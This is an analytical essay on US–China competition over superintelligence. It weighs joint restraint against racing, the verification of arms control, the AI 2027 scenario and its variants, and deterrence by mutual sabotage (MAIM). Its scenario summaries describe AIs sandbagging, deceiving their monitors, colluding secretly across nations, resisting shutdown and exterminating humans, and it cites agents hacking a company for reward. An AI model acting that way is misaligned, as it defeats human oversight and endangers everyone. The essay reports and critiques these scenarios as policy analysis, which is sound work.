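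James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts the first assumption. He argues that AGI would not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, partly because nobody could test such a strike under real conditions. If he is right, China has less to fear from an American project and the United States has less to gain. The two countries could still compete for economic strength and better conventional weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* does not argue against that competition, and it says that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

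### How likely loss of control would have to be

The 10% risk in the paper's example is only an illustration, and there is no good estimate to replace it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but that figure is not an estimate of how often such AI would escape control. They also cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that present systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Advanced systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, so engineers in a hurry could believe they had made a system safe when they had not. None of this gives a probability that superintelligence would escape control.

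The level of risk that makes restraint better than racing depends on how much a government values restraint. Let a controlled victory again be worth 1, disaster 0 and joint restraint *r*. If *r* is 0.9, restraint is the better choice once the risk of disaster exceeds 10%. If *r* is 0.5, the risk must exceed 50%, whether it comes from loss of control alone or from several dangers combined. For example, if war, loss of control and a domestic takeover each had an independent 20% chance of occurring, a lone racer would avoid all three about 51% of the time. Racing and restraint would then be almost equally attractive to a government with an *r* of 0.5.

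A country that wants only security should put *r* close to 1, which is why Katzke and Futerman can reach their conclusion without estimating the risk. The value of joint restraint also depends on how long it lasts. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between two governments might then only delay its development. The delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems.

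### Telling a superintelligence project from ordinary AI

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could work, using a theory of arms control from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. In this theory, inspection works best when military uses of a technology are easy to tell from civilian ones, because inspectors then need to see little. It also works better when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors then learn few unrelated secrets. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both. It would need the very largest data centres, and since superintelligence does not exist yet, nothing depends on it. States could protect other secrets by keeping the project's training computers separate from those that run military AI.

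Vaynman and Volpe, in their contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors could not check compliance without learning military and commercial secrets. They expect verification for the large general-purpose models behind today's AI to require access to algorithms and training data, and they say their analysis also covers AGI.

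The disagreement is partly about how superintelligence would arrive. A secret government programme with its own buildings and staff might stand out. But if companies reached superintelligence through a series of commercial models, each helping to build the next, the decisive training run might take place in a data centre that already served millions of customers. Satellites could find the building but not show what was running inside, and a ban on the largest training runs would hurt ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

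Their claims about secrecy are at least consistent. A project too large to hide would be open to both attack and inspection, while one that could be hidden would be less likely to provoke a war but would make a treaty harder to trust.

### Citizens, states and leaders

Joint restraint could be best for the citizens of both countries even if each state, or the people who run it, would gain most by racing while the other held back. A leader who expects to command a superintelligence may welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger. Companies may have their own reasons to race. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying over the Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups that gained from competition exaggerated foreign dangers. If leaders follow their own interests, the two governments could be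 in a prisoner's dilemma even though their citizens would be in a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman answer part of this objection by saying that cooperation does not depend on states taking the perspective of humanity. War and loss of control threaten the state itself and its leaders, who would be obvious targets in a war and no safer than anyone else from a system that nobody controlled.

A president or party leader who orders a project also cannot be sure of ending up in command of it. The head of the laboratory or a general might take control, and AI Frontiers warns that one corrupt official or a sophisticated hack could be enough. A leader who fears a coup, whether in Beijing or Washington, therefore has a selfish reason for restraint. This argument will not persuade a leader who feels sure of controlling the project and thinks the other risks are small. It is more persuasive where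 legislators, generals and rival officials, who would lose power to the project, have a say in whether it goes ahead.

### If only one state is persuaded

Katzke and Futerman need their argument to hold for both governments. If it holds only for the United States, China would still race, and the United States would probably race too unless it could change China's payoffs or beliefs. All three dangers would then remain. The United States could still share safety research, because no country gains if its rival loses control. Rendall and colleagues give a Cold War precedent, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

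If the argument holds for China but not for the United States, an American crash programme could push a Chinese government that would have held back into racing or attacking. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not obviously trying to win a race to superintelligence, at least in public, and they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. But this does not show that China would accept joint restraint, because a country that planned to copy American systems, as Mueller suggests China might, would also show few signs of racing while the Americans were ahead. If the United States stopped, China would have less to copy and would have to choose between stopping too and taking the lead itself.

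## AI 2027 and its race and slowdown endings

Katzke and Futerman need both governments to accept their argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, the trailing country comes to want a mutual halt, but the leading country refuses.

The story splits into its race and slowdown endings in October 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. They wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then a second branch in which humans stay in control. They describe both as forecasts. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

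The leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, are fictional.

### The choices that lead to October 2027

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has always distrusted software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him to nationalise AI research. Over the next year the best researchers merge into a single collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Centralising makes better use of scarce chips and makes the project harder to sabotage.

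Chinese intelligence officers believe they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can take the current model or wait for a better one and risk being locked out. They wait, and in February 2027 their spies steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The US President, who has just decided against nationalising OpenBrain, now adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. He also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because 40% of China's AI compute is already at the guarded site.

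By August AIs are doing most of the research, and both governments believe that a small lead in AI will soon become a large military one. Kokotajlo and colleagues give these figures:

| August 2027 | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of world AI compute | 70% for all companies, 20% for OpenBrain | 10%, nearly all of it working for DeepCent |
| Speed of algorithmic research, compared with humans working without AI | 25 times | 10 times |
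| Position | Two months ahead | Two months behind |

At 25 times the normal speed, OpenBrain makes about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress each month. OpenBrain's speed-up was 10 times in June, so DeepCent is roughly two months behind. DeepCent has fewer chips and slower research, so it will probably fall further behind.

The White House backs OpenBrain. It tightens chip export controls, has the company's employees wiretapped and draws up plans to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors. The Pentagon prepares options for attacking Chinese data centres. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but officials would rather extend the American lead. China fears losing, so it has an interest in a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

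In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research but misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. Agent-3, an older model that helps to monitor it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks a lot about deception and takeover, though neither finding is proof. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company.

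The committee hears that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down unless it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, likewise describes the choice as between the risk of losing the arms race and the risk of a misaligned AI. Joint restraint has almost disappeared from the discussion, although China sought it two months earlier. The British railway memorandum that Jervis criticised had a similar gap. Kokotajlo and colleagues also point out that the executives and defence officials making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

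### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company.

By November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary now wants a halt, because he realises that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government and because Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause treaty, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

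After that, the AIs do the important bargaining. In 2028 China's DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned, works out what Agent-5 is doing, and the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each warns its own country's military about the other country's weapons, and both militaries hand over more control. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace under which both countries will replace the two AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to want both nations to flourish. The governments accept, but Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

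The United States therefore signs a deal with China only after both governments have lost the ability to check what they are signing. A pause in November 2027 might also have come too late, because Agent-5 was already deceiving its overseers. But it would have had a better chance of working, since the AIs did not yet run the armed forces.

### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that humans can read, which makes it easier to supervise but less capable. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain doesn't get back to Agent-4's October level until January 2028.

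To make up for the lost time, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The other 20% in American hands is too scattered or too important to move, according to a note in *AI 2027*. The companies' leaders accept token payments and places in the merged project. The result looks much like the national project Aschenbrenner wants, except that he would build a long lead before using it for safety, while the government in *AI 2027* uses up a short lead first and then rebuilds it.

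In December OpenBrain and DeepCent have equally capable AIs, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. China fears that the American lead will soon be insurmountable. It wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss stopping AI development, merging the two research programmes and creating an international regulator. The engineers think that monitoring devices attached to chips could make an agreement work, even if each side hid a few small data centres, because these could not keep up with the large monitored ones. The governments still do nothing, because neither wants to be seen giving in or trusts the devices to catch the other cheating.

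By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a research speed-up of 200 times against DeepCent's 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. The President asks the latest model, Safer-3, for advice. It sets out three strategies: hold back while China races, race for an overwhelming advantage at some risk of nuclear war, or make a deal. In its assessment, a slower pace would also reduce the remaining danger of losing control of its successors. The President chooses to race. In April some of those involved beg for more time to check Safer-4, the first superintelligence, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

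The slowdown in AI 2027 is a few months of caution at one American company. China never slows down, and the United States uses those months to concentrate its compute before returning to the race. There is no treaty until July 2028, and the treaty does not stop AI development.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American AI Safer-4 and the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 negotiate a treaty between their countries. DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space, and Safer-4 gets the larger share because it and the United States are stronger. They also write a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries almost everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. In 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government, and most countries join a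 world government that the United States clearly controls.

At home, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the most powerful AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee gives up that power. Katzke and Futerman describe this concentration of power as a danger to democracy, and solving the technical alignment problem doesn't remove it.

*AI 2027* favors the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but rejects many of the later choices in both branches. It also describes its slowdown ending as optimistic about how easily researchers could fix a misaligned AI. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later plan, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), that plan calls for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown".

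Rodriguez and Cox also report that Vice-President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know.

### Deadlock for the leader, and something less certain for the follower

The scenario contains four moments at which the two countries might have agreed to hold back:

| Moment | American position | American response | Chinese position on a deal |
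| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2027, before the split | Two months ahead | Prefers to extend its lead | Seeks arms control |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months ahead | Refuses a pause treaty | Offers large concessions |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level, with five times the compute | Does not trust verification | Wants a slowdown but does not trust verification |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Slightly ahead | Chooses to race instead of making a deal | Makes vague threats of war |

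The American refusal of November 2027 suggests that the game is deadlock. The United States might also refuse in a prisoner's dilemma, for fear that the other side would cheat, but OpenBrain's leaders don't mention cheating. They want to continue because they expect to win. The President makes a similar choice in February 2028, when Safer-3 presents a deal as one of three possible strategies and he chooses to race instead.

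In December 2027, by contrast, the two sides have equally good AIs, and distrust and pride stop them from agreeing. That failure could happen in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The deadlock seems to depend on the size of the American lead, which fits the earlier calculation that the United States stops wanting a treaty once *p*, its chance of a controlled victory, is high enough.

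But *p* is what leaders believe, and in the race ending they think they are close to victory when their own AI is working against them. With proof that Agent-4 was misaligned, a President with the same values might have wanted a pause. Judging by the slowdown ending, the effect would be temporary. Once OpenBrain believes it has fixed the problem, its leaders become confident again and the government goes back to trying to win. Progress on safety can therefore make a treaty less likely, by raising the leader's expected payoff from a race.

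China clearly prefers joint restraint to a joint race, but it races when the United States races. In January 2028, DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but sees no way to slow down without falling further behind. To be in a prisoner's dilemma, China would also have to race when it was sure that the United States had stopped, and the scenario never shows that case. The closest case is October 2027 in the slowdown ending, when DeepCent rushes ahead while OpenBrain trains a weaker model. But OpenBrain had only slowed down, and China had no guarantee that it would stay slow. The General Secretary's fear of misalignment in the race ending fits an assurance game better. China could still be in a prisoner's dilemma, so the correct entry for the first of the three questions is "unstated".

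The uncertainty about China's preferences doesn't affect the plot, because a United States with deadlock preferences races whatever China does, and China races in response under either ranking. It would matter if the United States became willing to negotiate, because a treaty would need penalties as well as inspections if China had prisoner's dilemma preferences.

China's interest in a treaty may also depend on its being behind. If DeepCent were ahead and its engineers thought they could control their AI, Beijing might ask the same question as OpenBrain's leaders.

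### How the AIs make a deal stick

The AIs don't trust each other either, but unlike the governments, they have a way to enforce an agreement. They design Consensus-1 to uphold the treaty above all else, and then design chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace, so that neither gains much by backing out partway. Once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that breaks the treaty will be opposed by the AI running on its own chips as well as its rival's.

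A treaty-enforcing AI would solve a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side could gain by cheating. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody can build such an AI today, but that it will become easy once people know how to align a superintelligence. This makes it less useful to governments that want to slow down because they do not yet know how to align one, since they could not trust the treaty-enforcing AI either. In the race ending, the governments trust it anyway, and it kills their citizens.

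Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude from the scenario as a whole that the race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". They expect that, by default, the leading country will build up a decisive advantage. Its rivals will push for a deal to prevent this and, if they can't get one, may fight rather than submit. These categories can overlap. The treaty of July 2028 is a deal for the White House, but Beijing is unknowingly surrendering by agreeing to it.

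The conclusion also depends on the lead becoming decisive. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to more people. If it mainly spreads those capabilities, the United States and China could keep competing for decades without a war, a deal or a surrender.

### A variant with three American companies

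In *AI 2027* OpenBrain dominates, whereas in early 2026 several American companies were competing for the lead. A variant published that year, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. In this variant, Agent-4 also resists when humans try to shut it down. The scenario assumes slightly easier alignment and a more competent US government too, so its better outcome cannot be credited to competition alone.

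Competition leads the companies to release powerful models earlier. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The deaths, together with rising unemployment, make the public and Congress pay attention. When evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the President has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other. The results are ambiguous but troubling enough that he orders Agent-4's shutdown. The United States seriously considers a pause with China for the first time and funds technology to verify one.

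By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and formed an alliance with DeepCent's misaligned model. Agent-4 later publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. The United States responds by offering a share of its compute to countries that allow American inspectors into their large data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and begin using Agent-4.

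In December 2027 Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States continues. The Americans have just regained a narrow lead and are tempted to ignore the threats. The crisis is now a game of chicken, and Elara-3, which is aligned with its makers, advises them to negotiate because the two misaligned AIs behind many of the threats don't fear retaliation as humans would.

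The misaligned AIs propose a settlement that gives DeepCent's model half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter to manage for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they still get three-quarters because Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and won't risk losing everything.

In this variant, the countries do restrain themselves together. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months and station foreign inspectors at the remaining sites. They later let AI development resume under a speed limit. But they accept these limits under threat from AIs that no government controls, so the variant doesn't show that the United States and China would choose joint restraint without that threat.

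Kokotajlo finds the sequence too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar events often occur in his group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. He also admits that the original slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 lets humans shut it down without a fight.

The variant's author tried endings without Consensus-1 or with a different version of it, but ran into problems and was surprised to finish so close to the original. He took the idea from *AI 2027*, so the similarity is only weak evidence that real negotiations would go the same way. His practical lesson is that crude inspections could sustain the treaty only because people had invested in verification before the crisis.

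### Objections to the geopolitics

*AI 2027 Response*, a forum post, makes two criticisms of the original story. The first is that the story concentrates on OpenBrain and DeepCent and neglects other American companies, whose political influence would make nationalisation harder. The variant partly answers this objection by adding strong rivals, but in both stories the President merges the companies within weeks and meets little effective resistance. In *AI 2027* the companies' leaders cooperate because they get a role in the new project, but a company that thought it could win alone might prefer to go to court.

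The second criticism is that Agent-5 and its much weaker Chinese counterpart would be unlikely to make a pact. A weaker party can still have something to offer. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 offers its betrayal of China, and the division of space reflects the difference in strength. The pact in the race ending is harder to defend. Agent-5 is far ahead by 2028, and the main reason AI 2027 gives for the compromise is that the AIs did not want to fight each other.

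Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the story gives the benefits of advanced AI to only one side. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a world able to build the scenario's weapons could also build much better defences, including against biological attack. He accepts that many of these defences look unrealistic on a short timeline, but so does much of the scenario's technology. If he is right, a lead is worth less and a country takes a smaller risk by slowing down. His argument is strongest while humans still have AIs they can trust. By 2030 in the race ending, no AI independent of Consensus-1 is left to run the defences.

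Events in Taiwan could also change the course of the race. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks urge action against the island, where the chipmaker TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, but no invasion follows. In a counter-scenario, *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, the destruction of TSMC leaves both countries short of chips, and replacement factories will take more than four years to build. Both governments still want to race, but neither can increase its compute much. The shortage would give researchers more time without any agreement between the two countries, but the event that destroyed the factories would itself do harm.

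Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* casts doubt on the Chinese decision that starts the story of *AI 2027*, though it does not discuss the scenario. It argues that the United States is running an arms race while China increasingly competes to improve AI products and get people to use them. A government with those priorities might never pool its chips and researchers in a rush to AGI. DeepCent would then probably be much more than two months behind in October 2027, and the committee could shelve Agent-4 at little risk. The General Secretary in *AI 2027* starts with similar priorities, since he prefers manufacturing to software, and changes his mind only when he sees how far ahead the Americans are getting.

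## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *AI 2027*, American leaders refuse a halt because they expect to win, and China can offer them concessions but can't make them expect to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and that a state expecting this would not make the bid. Under this arrangement, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the trailing country could make the leader expect to lose.

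A rival has reason to fear a superintelligence project whether the leader keeps control of the system or loses it, and promises would do little to ease that fear. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt, for example, that an American promise of peaceful use would reassure Russia.

The main target of sabotage is an "intelligence recursion" rather than ordinary AI development. In a recursion, AIs do AI research with full autonomy, and the worry is that this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

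Hendrycks and his co-authors call MAIM the default, which makes it a forecast, but they also recommend it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the forecast and the recommendation are hard to separate. A defender of the paper replies in a comment under their article that large AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, and that states should keep them so. The forecast could be right even if the advice is bad. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, so some sabotage is likely under any policy. Whether a government would go further is less certain. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI is currently normal, while firing missiles at a data centre is not.

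### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

The possible responses escalate from espionage and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A rival that starts with a milder response gives the leader a chance to back down and finds out whether that response is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to stop this from sliding into war. Governments would spell out the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general one. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike killed fewer people, and would not harden them against attack. Inspections would reduce the need to guess at a rival's progress, and the two sides might eventually share an off-switch for dangerous projects. (*AI 2040: Plan A* also relies on each side's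 compute being exposed to the other, but under a treaty.)

Alongside deterrence, they recommend nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. The United States and China could therefore keep competing as long as neither made a bid for dominance. This rules out the kind of national project Aschenbrenner wants, because it would invite sabotage. They also reject a voluntary moratorium. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept one without a way to detect and stop violations.

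These aims partly conflict. Laboratories would have to protect model weights from criminals while leaving their projects open to attack by a foreign government. Competition in ordinary AI also brings both countries closer to the recursion that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

### Sabotage as a game of three moves

The games described so far had two moves, race and restrain, and both sides chose at once. MAIM adds a third move, sabotage, and the sides take turns. The leading state moves first, its rival responds, and the leader then decides whether to retaliate.

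| Leader | Rival | Leader again | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | | | Neither side dominates |
| Advances | Tolerates it | | The leader may dominate, or may lose control of its AI |
| Advances | Sabotages | Backs down | The leader loses its project, at least for a time |
| Advances | Sabotages | Retaliates | War, possibly nuclear |

Each player reasons backward from the last move. In Wildeford and Delaney's reconstruction of the argument, the United States is in the lead. China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight, so the United States would back down after an attack. China knows this and would therefore attack if the United States pressed ahead. The United States anticipates the attack and limits its AI development from the start. If everyone reasons correctly, no sabotage on the higher rungs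 takes place.

The last two moves resemble a game of chicken. Each side wants the other to give way, and war is the worst outcome for the leader and perhaps for both. The leader therefore benefits from seeming willing to fight. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could refuse to accept deterrence by sabotage. It would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a sabotage regime without agreed limits, and it would keep a decisive American victory possible.

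A simple condition shows what such a policy would do to the threat. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if

*s × L > q × W*

where *L* is the loss it expects from tolerating the project, *s* is the chance that sabotage prevents that loss, *q* is the chance that the leader answers with war, and *W* is what the war would cost the rival. (This ignores the cost of the sabotage itself.) Say that *L* is 60 and *W* is 100. If sabotage has an even chance of working, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of war is below 30%. If it works nine times in ten, the limit rises to 54%. Hardening lowers *s*, and a commitment to retaliate raises *q*. The stabilising measures push the other way, since an unhardened data centre is easier to disable and a remote one gives the leader less reason to go to war.

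American policy may already have raised *q*. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders, faced with that possibility, might prefer to risk domination.

A credible threat of sabotage can enforce restraint by turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by racing while the other holds back. If the other state can wreck the racer's project, racing alone leaves the racer worse off than joint restraint would. A state that holds back also has less to fear from a rival that cheats, because it can respond with sabotage instead of racing too.

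Deterrence might even shift a leader out of deadlock. In the earlier example, the United States refused a treaty because it had a 0.8 chance of a controlled victory and valued joint restraint at 0.5. If sabotage stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance would fall to 0.4 and the treaty would become the better choice.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough capacity to sabotage them. If only one country could sabotage the other, it could use sabotage to win the race, much as Harris and Harris want the United States to disrupt Chinese projects while protecting its own. The attacker must also be willing to stop, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when two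 states play a prisoner's dilemma only once.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney, building on a critique by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, explain why this works. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and its source is clear. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, a cyberattack may be hard to trace, and nobody knows how well an attack on an AI project would work.

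Mazarr has since put the objection more sharply. He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this description. They say MAIM was never about retaliation, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. In their view, MAIM needs neither secure retaliation nor attribution, because a state that disables a dangerous project has achieved its aim even if nobody learns who did it.

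That answers the objection that MAIM doesn't meet the conditions for MAD, but it weakens the claim that MAIM would be stable. Unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. The point about attribution is also hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it is going too far, but a rival that doesn't know who attacked it can't tell whose limits it has exceeded, and it might not even recognise a failed training run as an attack.

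### Whether sabotage costs enough to deter

Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state would lose about as much by halting its programme as by having someone wreck it. If so, it might as well try. The objection turns on two quantities. Let a successful project be worth 1 to the leader and joint restraint *r*, and let a wrecked project leave it worse off than joint restraint by *c*. If the leader would not retaliate, holding back is the better choice when

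*c > (1 − s)(1 − r) / s*

With *r* at 0.5 and sabotage that works 90% of the time, *c* need only be about 0.06. The loss of billions of dollars in hardware and the risk of a worse attack next time might be enough to reach that. If sabotage works only half the time, *c* must exceed 0.5, so losing the project would have to be worse than total defeat. The RAND objection therefore has little force if sabotage is reliable, but becomes much stronger as sabotage becomes more likely to fail.

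There are good reasons to expect sabotage to be unreliable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours stopping the development of smarter-than-human AI.) Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the essay draws on, the two countries often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI more slowly. The exercises are a small sample, and their rules may have limited what an attack could do.

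MIRI concludes that an effective deterrent would have to rely on punishment, threatening assets unrelated to AI. Deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a rival's effort fail, is usually more stable. Threats of punishment are more likely to lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Such a state has to spend money and effort protecting its project, which slows it down, and it may choose safer methods if rivals tie their threats specifically to recursion. This is a more modest claim than that MAIM would deter the state from racing. They also don't believe a state would actually press on if rivals responded this way, but they offer no evidence about how governments weigh a prize this large.

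"Jackpot Jinx" argues that MAIM has no equilibrium of the kind that kept the nuclear peace, because superintelligence might bring its owner an almost unlimited gain. On this view, a prize that large makes racing better than restraint whatever the rival does, and makes attacking the rival look better than restraint too.

The conclusion is too strong as game theory. If racing is best for each side whatever the other does, a joint race is an equilibrium, though a bad one. Treating the prize as infinite also breaks the calculation, because even a tiny chance of winning would justify any finite loss, and an infinite loss from an uncontrolled AI would leave the expected payoff undefined. The argument is stronger if the prize is large but finite. With sabotage that works nine times in ten, raising the value of victory from 1 to 10 in the example above would raise the *c* needed to deter the leader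 from about 0.06 to just over 1. But a prize that lets one state dominate the other also raises the rival's loss, *L*, which makes the rival's threat more believable. Higher stakes therefore make both the race and the sabotage more likely.

### Red lines

Deterrence also depends on both sides knowing what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI on their own. Critics reply that a laboratory can cross such a line gradually, which Wildeford and Delaney call salami slicing. It can hand a little more of its research to AIs each month, and no single month's change would seem worth a war.

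*Refining MAIM* adds that the line comes very late. A model that is good at ordinary programming is likely to be good at AI research too, so little separates permitted work from forbidden work. If a recursion moved fast, rivals might not recognise it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, long enough to act. They also deny that a line has to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

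The power grid is a poor parallel because everyone notices when it fails, whereas a laboratory can automate its research gradually without any such visible event. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers reliable observation harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to make the threat. Talks could solve this problem if both governments wanted them to. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with vague red lines and clarifying them through dialogue, with early acts of sabotage as a last resort if dialogue fails. Their reply shows that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, but it doesn't explain how a government would distinguish an intelligence recursion from heavily automated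 research before it was too late.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at activities that outsiders can see more easily, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating compute in large data centres. Foreign governments could then detect a breach with years to spare. But states would be deterring advanced AI in general, so the competition that Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve would also have to stop.

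### Escalation

According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the largest data centres are exposed because they are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily. The two claims concern different tasks. An attacker might need to disable only the few sites running a recursion to interrupt it, but would have to do far more to stop the country from starting again elsewhere.

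The RAND critics worry most about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's projects with near-paranoia and may start a war over a misreading. A state close to superintelligence would have another reason to hurry, because success might let it block an attack.

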